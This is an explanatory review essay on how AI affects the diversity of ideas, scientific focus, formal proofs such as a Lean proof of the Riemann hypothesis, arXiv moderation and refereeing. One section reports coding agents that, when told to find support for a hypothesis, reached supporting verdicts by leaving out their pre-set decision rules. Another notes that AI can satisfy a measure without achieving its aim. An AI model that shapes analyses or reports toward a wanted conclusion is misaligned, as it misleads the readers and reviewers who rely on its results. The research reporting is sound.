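But the stories by writers with access to AI were also more like one another. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity to the rest of the group rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and by 0.7 with five. Stories by unaided writers spanned about 8 points, so the shift was roughly a tenth of that range. The stories were also about 4 points more similar to the ideas GPT-4 supplied. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI while readers get a narrower choice of stories.

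Later experiments have mostly also found that AI narrows the range of ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people working with AI produced ideas about 0.86 standard deviations less diverse than those of people working alone. This is a large effect, but the studies predate today's models.

Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, suggests that writers who regularly use a model don't notice and steer away from obvious ideas because they get plenty of practice at steering the model and polishing its output, but very little at judging originality. They can see that a paragraph is good but not what other people got from the same model, and the first good suggestion removes the motive to look for a second. Mikeda has not tested this proposal. Another review, *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models,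 and Partners*, cautions that several processes may be at work, from a person's fixation on a suggestion to the wording of the prompt, and that the evidence doesn't establish a single mechanism linking them.

### Product ideas from students and from GPT-4

Researchers can isolate what the models themselves contribute by comparing ideas that AI writes alone with ideas from unaided people. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, using ideas from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Fifty students on an American MBA course had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less, such as a high-heeled shoe that converts for comfortable walking. The researchers drew 200 of these proposals at random and had GPT-4 write another 200 to the same brief. For half of the GPT-4 proposals, they first showed GPT-4 six successful ideas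 from earlier classes.

College-age Americans then said how likely they would be to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's, and 49% for those GPT-4 wrote after seeing examples. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Its writing style doesn't seem to explain its higher ratings, because ratings barely changed when GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in that style.

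People rated GPT-4's ideas as slightly less novel than the students', at 36% to 37% against 41%. The bigger difference was that GPT-4's ideas were more alike. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4, or 0.43 when GPT-4 was given examples. Terwiesch and colleagues then had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas to even out differences in style. Between 80% and 90% of the gap in similarity remained, so most of it came from what the ideas were about.

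They also reanalysed data from three earlier studies, whose participants had proposed sustainable businesses, imagined the consequences of hypothetical events, or thought up new uses for everyday objects. The AI ideas were less varied in every comparison, by each of three measures, but the size of the gap differed greatly. For everyday objects, GPT-3's ideas had an average similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.17 for people's ideas. For sustainable businesses, the score was 0.38 for people's solutions and between 0.56 and 0.68 for solutions from people working with GPT-4.

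A company might reasonably not care that GPT-4's ideas were less varied than the students'. It can throw bad ideas away, so it needs only the best ones to be good, and GPT-4 supplied most of those. The students' extra variety included many weak ideas, and the less a student's idea resembled the GPT-4 idea most like it, the less people wanted to buy it. GPT-4 and the students produced equal numbers of ideas that scored above the median on both appeal and novelty.

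This is a good argument for one company using AI on one product. It is weaker for a market where a hundred companies do the same, because many of them would find the same good ideas. The ratings also measure what people would buy after reading a short description, so they may undervalue a product that takes some getting used to.

### What brings variety back

Terwiesch and colleagues then tested several remedies using the same product brief. The table shows the diversity of 100 ideas from each source, measured as one minus the average similarity between ideas.

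| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o with varied personas | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students chose | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per new chat | 0.45 |

Newer models generally did better than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model that reasons before it answers, scored only 0.50 because it kept proposing desk organisers. A pool of ideas from four companies' models statistically matched the students' ideas. However, the pool scored less than 0.01 above the best single model in it, so choosing a good model achieved nearly as much as combining four.

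Giving GPT-4o a different persona in each session, such as a nursing student on night shifts, raised its score from 0.68 to 0.76. Random design constraints also helped, while random Shakespeare sonnets did little. But in the reanalysed data on sustainable businesses, ideas from prompts with random personas were more alike than ideas from plain prompts in all four comparisons. When the researchers told a model to keep making its ideas bolder, diversity fell sharply, partly because many of the bolder products now had a scent.

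The last row of the table may be the most informative about society. When GPT-4o writes a hundred ideas in one chat, it can use its earlier answers to avoid repetition. When it writes each idea in a new chat, it starts every time from the ideas it produces most often. Thousands of people separately asking a chatbot for a business idea are in the second situation. They word their requests differently and mention their own circumstances, which should make the ideas more varied, but none of them can see what the others received.

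Another option is to generate more ideas, since each extra one costs almost nothing. The researchers measured the distance from each student idea to the closest one by GPT-4o. Increasing the AI pool from 100 ideas to 1,000 cut the average distance from 0.55 to 0.48. The paper describes this as nearly human-level coverage, but the distance fell by only an eighth, and some student ideas remained far from anything GPT-4o had written. These tests of remedies also measured only variety, so they don't show whether buyers would like the more varied ideas as much.

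### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Pooling models from different companies helps only if the models produce different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that they mostly produce similar ones. They gave 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

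A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Some matched word for word. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

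In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the 1,250 answers, they saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried to reproduce this result with 15 newer models and reanalysed answers shared by Jiang's team. Their results did not support the division into two groups. A flat chart can show only two dimensions of the vectors, and in the new data those two captured between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic. When they looked for groups using all the dimensions, they found more than two.

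Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to. In their own set of 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and other comparisons included a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. Of the answers from Jiang's team, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. The claim that the answers form two clusters therefore fails, but they still vary little, because one comparison dominates and the others are rare. The rare answers do show that the models can produce alternatives without retraining. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so they are a poor guide to the other topics.

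The second objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to *different* requests, which is only about 0.1. An answer about a fictional religion and one about the oxygen in the air share almost nothing, so any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a setting meant to add variety.

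An excess of two to three times therefore remains under the stricter test. Even this comparison could understate the problem, because the different ideas also came from AI models. If the models share a style, that similarity would raise the baseline and hide some of the convergence.

Neither paper shows whether people would do any better. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and human writers might also use it most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small online pilot, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and discarded the results.

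Schaeffer and colleagues also disagree with Jiang and colleagues about the remedy. They quote *Artificial Hivemind* as calling for solutions in how companies train models. Another version of the paper is more cautious. It presents training as one part of a broader approach and acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a simpler remedy: rewording the request, for example by asking for something other than what most language models would say. Across twelve topics, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

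### A comparison with people

Some other tasks do have a human baseline. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with unaided people on very short stories, smartphone slogans and new uses for everyday objects. They divided each model's diversity by the human figure, so a score of 1 means the model's ideas are as varied as people's.

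All nine combinations of model and task scored below 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 on slogans, and the three models scored between 0.37 and 0.49 on stories. If some of the human volunteers secretly used AI to write their slogans, the true gap on that task is probably larger.

The result depends heavily on the measure, however. For everyday objects, Azad and Baten also counted how often two answers named the same use, such as a shoe as a doorstop. By that count the models scored between 0.72 and 0.94. Claude's answers scored 0.72, compared with 0.31 on vector similarity. The models still repeated themselves more than people did, but by much less than vector similarity suggested.

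Azad and Baten use these gaps to estimate how the cost of a shared model grows as more people adopt it. If X other people use the model and Δ is the extra similarity between its outputs, compared with people's, the expected share of an idea's distinctiveness that its author loses is

1 − e^(−XΔ).

For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ is 0.33. With one other user, an advertiser would lose 28% of the value of having a distinctive slogan, and with ten, 96%. A writer who would gladly use AI if no one else did might therefore regret it once everyone else uses it too. The formula treats extra similarity as the chance of a clash with each additional user, and assumes that those chances are independent. It is more useful for explaining why adoption matters than for forecasting losses.

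Azad and Baten found that giving the models varied personas generally brought them closer to people, as did raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often. With personas, Claude's score on slogans rose from 0.67 to 0.96.

### Questions, suggestions and rewrites

People rarely publish a model's first output unchanged, so how they work with it should affect how varied their ideas remain. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in Britain for new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and lights. Some worked without AI, and others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The rest had the same model rewrite their idea, suggest improvements, or provide facts and analogies followed by questions to help them develop it.

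Four innovation specialists at a car manufacturer rated the ideas. Diversity here is the distance between each idea and the average of the others in its group, so the figures aren't comparable with those for product ideas above.

| How AI took part | Quality | Diversity | Sense of ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.34 | 6.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.38 | 5.0 |
| AI made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.33 | 5.2 |
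| AI asked questions | 2.96 | 0.38 | 5.7 |
| AI rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.31 | 5.0 |

Ideas were best on average, but least varied, when the AI rewrote them. Quality also improved when the AI asked questions, and the ideas stayed as varied as those people produced with the ordinary chatbot. In a sample of 20 conversations per group, 90% of the people whose idea the AI rewrote simply accepted the new version, while everyone who got questions added something substantial. One person started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls, learned from the AI that the cameras work in the dark, and turned the idea into a personal security system.

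Participants rated the version with questions as much more demanding than the rewriting, and the extra effort may be why it worked. The ideas were also more their own, since they had done more of the thinking and did not just feel that they had.

A second experiment, in which 640 people proposed products for students, had more mixed results. People who got questions again produced better ideas than those without AI, and more varied ideas than those who got a one-step rewrite. But their ideas weren't clearly more varied than those of people the AI led through several rounds, and were less varied than those of people who used the ordinary chatbot. Suggestions, which had done little for variety in the first experiment, now preserved it well. The ordinary chatbot didn't narrow or improve ideas in either experiment. Maier and colleagues think some of its users may have strayed from the brief,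 which would make their ideas look more varied than they should.

The effect of human involvement on variety also depends on the stage at which people contribute. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, the next wrote, and others reviewed and revised. All-AI chains produced stories that readers found more creative than those from all-human chains, but less varied. The researchers then put people into one role at a time. When a person planned the story, the results were as creative as the all-AI stories and more varied, and the variety lasted through the AI stages that followed. Human revision also added variety but made the stories less creative, while human writing or reviewing added much less variety.

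One reason may be that AI tended to keep and elaborate whatever it received, while people more often cut or transformed it. An unusual plan can therefore survive several rounds of AI revision. This fits the result for product ideas, where GPT-4o's ideas became more varied when it worked on problems that students had chosen. But starting with a person's idea isn't always enough. In the first car experiment, the people whose ideas the AI rewrote had first written their own in ten words at most, and the AI's elaboration made the ideas more alike. Such a brief idea may leave the model too much to fill in with details it commonly produces.

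### Has public writing become more alike?

If these effects added up across society, they should eventually show in what people publish, but they are hard to detect because other things about public writing also change over time. Liu reported earlier that conservatives in a Reddit forum began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals in another forum changed much less. Liu and Shu rechecked that result with 6 million comments and found that it was mostly an effect of comment length.

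The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Because shorter comments score as less similar, the group seemed to grow steadily more varied until late 2022, when that trend stopped. Replacing every comment with a random one of the same length reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups, and the difference disappeared once Liu and Shu controlled for length. The same replacement fully reproduced an apparent rise in similarity among 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

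Other evidence is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from the leading conference on human-computer interaction. After language models arrived, vocabulary became about 19% more varied by one measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. But shared four-word phrases became about a tenth more common than in the previous decade. The study suggests that researchers adopt AI unevenly and edit what it gives them, so published prose needn't be as uniform as a model's raw output.

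*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of writers' native languages in paper abstracts have grown weaker since language models came into use. The traces faded further when the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract, a test the study treats as an upper limit on what happens today. Losing these traces makes writing more uniform, but it may also keep reviewers from marking down good papers for their English.

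These field studies measure wording or overall similarity, and none counts ideas. Laboratory studies, which give everyone the same task, provide strong evidence that AI models working alone produce a narrower range of ideas than people do, and fairly strong evidence that people often produce a narrower range when they build on a model's suggestions. Outside the laboratory, people bring different problems to AI, and many still do most of their writing without AI. Researchers have found some convergence in how people write but have not yet established that AI is causing whole populations to produce a narrower range of ideas.

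## What has AI done to science and mathematics as shared work?

Science is a good place to look for a narrowing of ideas because scientists keep a public record of what they study and whose results they use. It is also a clear example of organised collective intelligence, in which people who have never met choose different problems, check one another's work and build on the results that hold up. AI could speed all of this up, but it could also draw people towards the same problems or produce results faster than anyone can check them.

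### Forty-one million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, because they wanted to study scientists who use AI as a tool.

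They trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise such papers from their titles and abstracts. On a sample that experts had labelled by hand, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total. It could not detect scientists who used AI without mentioning it.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead a research project, compared with 8.7 for the others. Teams that used AI were also smaller, with about two junior members instead of three.

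The results for science as a whole were less encouraging. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues see a conflict between what is good for a scientist's career and what is good for science, much like the one Doshi and Hauser found among story writers.

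### What the 4.63% measures

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers, much as other researchers have done with stories and product ideas. They took a batch of papers, averaged the vectors to find the batch's centre, c, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the vector of paper i. On a map, this would be like finding the midpoint of a group of towns and measuring how far away the most remote one is. A single odd paper can decide the result, so the researchers drew 1,000 batches in each field and compared the medians. They also calculated entropy, which is lower when papers crowd into a few topics, and AI papers scored lower on that too.

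The 4.63% is therefore a difference in distance, found by comparing AI papers with other papers. It doesn't measure the share of topics scientists have abandoned or a fall over time, although the paper's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied. If AI users cluster in the middle of a field and everyone else works as before, the field's range stays the same. It shrinks only if people who would have explored the edges move to the middle instead. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so even such a shift would have changed science as a whole very little so far. It could matter more as adoption grows. In biology, the share of papers using AI was about 52 times as high in 2025 as in 1980.

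Scientists seemed to use AI mainly where they had data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with it. AI may attract scientists to problems with plenty of data, or scientists who already work on such problems may be the ones who find AI useful. A geologist with a million satellite images has a use for software that classifies images, while a colleague with six drill cores does not. Even if both are studying what they would have studied anyway, the AI papers would still cover a narrower range of topics.

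Comparisons within fields rule out part of this explanation. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields, so AI being more common in some disciplines can't fully explain it. But even within a subfield, some problems have more data than others. A stronger test would follow scientists before and after they took up AI and compare them with similar scientists who never did. When Hao and colleagues studied productivity and citations, they did compare people with similar early careers, and the advantages remained. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

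The 22% fall in engagement may be a harmless result of AI tools spreading to distant subjects. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of papers that cite the same famous work but not one another. Yet the papers that cited an AI paper also covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper. Someone who borrows a method for spotting tumours to study diseased leaves has little reason to cite someone who uses it to study rocks.

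The worrying case is when two groups unknowingly do the same work. Hao and colleagues found that the most similar pairs of papers that shared a reference but didn't cite each other were 76.5% closer together than the most similar pairs that did cite each other. They take this as a sign of duplicated work, but some of the gap could be chance, because their sample contained about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and a larger sample tends to contain closer matches.

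Most of this record also predates language models. The methods scientists used most included support vector machines and principal component analysis, older techniques for classifying and simplifying data. The generative AI period starts only at the end of 2022, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of it preliminary, though its results agree with the earlier ones. Language models could change the pattern in either direction. A scientist with six drill cores can ask a chatbot for help with reading and coding, so AI no longer favours data-rich problems as strongly. But she may get the same advice as everyone else. James Evans, a co-author of the paper, has warned that AI could create methodological monocultures, according to the University of Chicago.

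### Forty AI analyses of one question

If AI is creating monocultures, AI systems should analyse the same data in much the same way. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a question from an earlier project, in which Breznau and colleagues asked 73 research teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. The teams all had the same survey data, but they chose different countries, years and statistical models, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

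Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each, with no memory of earlier runs, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. The human verdicts in the table come from 72 teams in the original project.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
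| Average estimates per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Estimates statistically indistinguishable from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Typical overlap between two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Concluded that immigration reduces support | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| Same conclusion when told to look for support | not tested | 90% | 25% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it. This holds for the number of analyses each agent ran, but not for how much the analyses overlapped. The overlap score divides the number of choices two analyses share by the number that either one made, so a higher score means less variety. By this measure, Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human teams', while Codex's were much more alike.

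The agents were also less adventurous than people in choosing which countries to include, but they planned checks that no human team had, such as dropping one country at a time to see whether the result held. Alizadeh and colleagues found no exact match in about 857,000 comparisons between an agent's analysis and a human one. A research community that used both agents and people would probably explore more of the possible methods than one that used either alone.

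The bigger problem appeared when the researchers told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Yet its estimates barely changed, with the share that clearly favoured the hypothesis rising from 19% to 26%, which could easily be chance.

Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving out the rule for judging the results. Under the neutral instructions, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring a clear negative effect in at least four of six outcomes. When told to look for support, it quoted such a rule in only two runs. Most of the plans without a rule led to a verdict of support.

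The experiment doesn't show whether AI agents are less honest than people, because Claude Code was doing roughly what it had been told to do and nobody gave the human teams the same instruction. A gentler prompt, which described the analyst as someone who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, didn't detectably change either agent's estimates or verdicts. Human teams with anti-immigration views, however, reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams did.

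All this comes from one dataset and one hypothesis, but it suggests what other scientists should check. A researcher who wants a particular answer can order many competent analyses and publish the conclusion she likes. Readers who see only that conclusion won't notice, but if they also have all the estimates and a decision rule she published beforehand, they can find out in minutes that her conclusion doesn't match them.

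### How a computer certifies a proof

Mathematicians have a much stronger way to check a conclusion. The mathematics of late 2026 is the best evidence so far that AI can extend what a scientific community can solve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, and it came with no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

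Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a teacher might write only 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A proof in Lean also needs a definition of "even" and a proved rule for taking the 2 outside the brackets. Lean's core, called the kernel, checks only whether each step obeys the rules, so it can certify a proof that no person understands.

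The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. If someone had defined "prime number" wrongly, a valid proof might establish something trivial. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean: does the formal statement match the ordinary one, does the code compile, does it prove that exact statement, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

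The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement, which belongs to Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and nothing weaker. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof as long as set theory is sound.

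Condorcet's voters needed this kind of independence. One faulty checker might approve a bad proof, but separately written programs are unlikely to share the same fault. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumption hidden in its 175,187 files. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

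### Whose achievement was it?

The proof relies on much shared human work. Its code builds directly on Mathlib, to which more than 700 people have contributed nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Probably no one has mastered all of that, so an AI system that can combine it is doing something the mathematical community had found very hard to do.

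Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach for months. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Proof checkers also make it easier for people to work together. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small parts, let different people or AI systems solve them, and reassemble the answer with confidence that every part is correct. They don't have to rely on a stranger's reputation. Until recently, writing formal proofs was very slow. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years writing a formal proof of about 500,000 lines for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

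Other AI results came in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release contained 377 results, according to Torres. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A success rate of around 9% would be poor for a mathematician, who could spend years on failed attempts, but a model's failed attempts use only computing time.

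About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, though he says he understood none of them. It is remarkable that an outsider could do this, but the check answers only some of Buzzard's questions, because a consistent proof may still prove something other than the result stated in the manuscript. By 12 November, many of the October results had not yet gone through Buzzard's full set of tests.

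Even a perfect formal proof may not confirm the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The paper shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof OpenAI announced with it. A mathematician who trusted the written proof because the Lean code compiled would be relying on a check of a different argument.

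### Certainty before understanding

McBurnett quotes Buzzard on the situation after the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Knowing that a theorem is true is useful even without knowing why. Many published theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the new proof. But knowing why a theorem is true also helps them guess what else might be true and where the method will stop working. Students can learn the reasoning, and other mathematicians can adapt it.

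De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By that definition, 17 million unread lines are not a proof. The definition describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but it is a poor reason to doubt the result. Mathematicians already accept the four-colour theorem, whose proof relies on a computer to check more cases than anyone would work through by hand. It makes more sense to say that the Riemann hypothesis is proved and that the work of explaining it has barely begun.

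Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides mathematical work into stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually putting it into textbooks in its most natural form. AI has greatly accelerated the first two. If the later stages don't keep up, Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which correct results accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He considers the last stage the most valuable and points out that AI depends on it, because models learn mathematics from the theories that people have already put in order.

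Better AI writing may not solve the problem. Tao thinks human proofs help readers partly because their unevenness, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, shows where the author struggled and where to slow down. A model that polishes every step equally can produce text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

AI might still help people catch up. Tao cites First Proof, a project in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four systems, which used models available in May 2026. Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the Riemann proof in the style of classical number theory. His 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. The shorter Lean version also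 has a 300,000-line edition meant for people to read. AI is already doing some of the work of extracting the proof's ideas, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that work to take years, according to Torres.

Some mathematicians are setting rules to make sure they still understand the reasoning in their work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Martin Hairer recommends actively looking for faults in an AI-assisted argument, tracing its sources, rewriting it in one's own words and disclosing any AI use that affects the mathematics. An author who has done all this can answer questions about the proof, and so passes the test of being able to give the reasons. Nobody could yet pass that test for the whole Riemann proof. Mathematicians can wait, because the theorem will still be true when they understand it, but a court or ministry that acts on an unexplained recommendation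 affects people immediately.

The wait could also harm mathematics. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. If prizes and jobs still go to whoever proves a theorem first, few people will want to spend years digesting a proof that a machine found in weeks.

### Too many papers to check

Outside formal mathematics, checking still depends mostly on people, and they are falling behind. Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, a free website where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the figures up to September 2026, and *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) adds those for October.

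| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, after the cap | 42,152 |

Submissions doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. She explains that before AI, a person could in practice write only so many papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond that number.

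Submissions still rose by 4.4% in October, to a record, but October is a day longer than September, and the number of papers per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed the growth. The cap can't do much about an increase that comes from many people posting one or two papers each. Large collaborations can also get round it by having their members take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) notes, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

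Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much volunteers can read instead of how much science people are doing. She argues that someone who uses AI and laboratory automation may get from one question to the next in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The cap is a serious burden on a productive and careful scientist. But a paper adds little to shared knowledge until someone else has read it, and AI has sped up writing more than reading.

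arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere, a change that The Decoder describes as using peer review as an external quality gate. In 2026 it threatened to ban authors who submit AI-generated material without checking it. Made-up references are one sign of such material, and a study by Zhao, Ginsparg and others found nearly 150,000 of them in papers posted to four preprint sites in 2025, according to *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*. The research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson supports the aim of the ban but doubts that it can work at this scale.

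### AI as a referee

If AI writes more papers than people can review, it may have to help review them. It can be very good at finding mistakes. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours after posting the draft that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the proof.

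AI review is easiest to use when it reports a mistake, because a person can check the page in question. Even a model that raises many false alarms may save a referee weeks. A report that nothing is wrong is harder to use, because an editor can't tell whether the paper is sound or the model missed a flaw unless someone repeats the work.

Referees who all consult one AI model can all make the same mistake, as can voters who share an adviser. If each of three referees independently has a 40% chance of missing a certain flaw, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If all three rely on a model that misses it only 20% of the time, all three will miss it 20% of the time, about three times as often. The editor still receives three reports, perhaps in three different styles, and can't easily tell that they amount to one opinion. Referees who first read the paper themselves and then ask a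 model what they missed would keep most of their independence and gain the model's help.

Tao expects AI to be a useful filter for catching unverified claims, missing credit to earlier work and incoherent writing before a paper reaches a referee. But authors can use AI too, and he warns that it is unusually good at satisfying a measure without achieving what the measure was supposed to indicate. A paper may pass the filter only because a model polished it until it did. Tao believes journals still need human referees, because a result becomes part of mathematics only when other mathematicians understand it well enough to accept and use it.

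## Can accurate AI advice drain the shared stock of knowledge?

Journals can find good referees only while enough people know a field well, and people usually get to know a field by working on problems of their own. If AI solves those problems for them, they may get better answers but leave less knowledge behind for others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this worry in which, under certain conditions, a community can end up with excellent personal advice and none of the general knowledge it needs to use that advice.

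They call this outcome knowledge collapse, a long-run state in which a community's general knowledge vanishes because people stop making the effort that renews it. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2025) and *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) use the same term for a narrowing in the range of knowledge people encounter, which is closer to homogenization.

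### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

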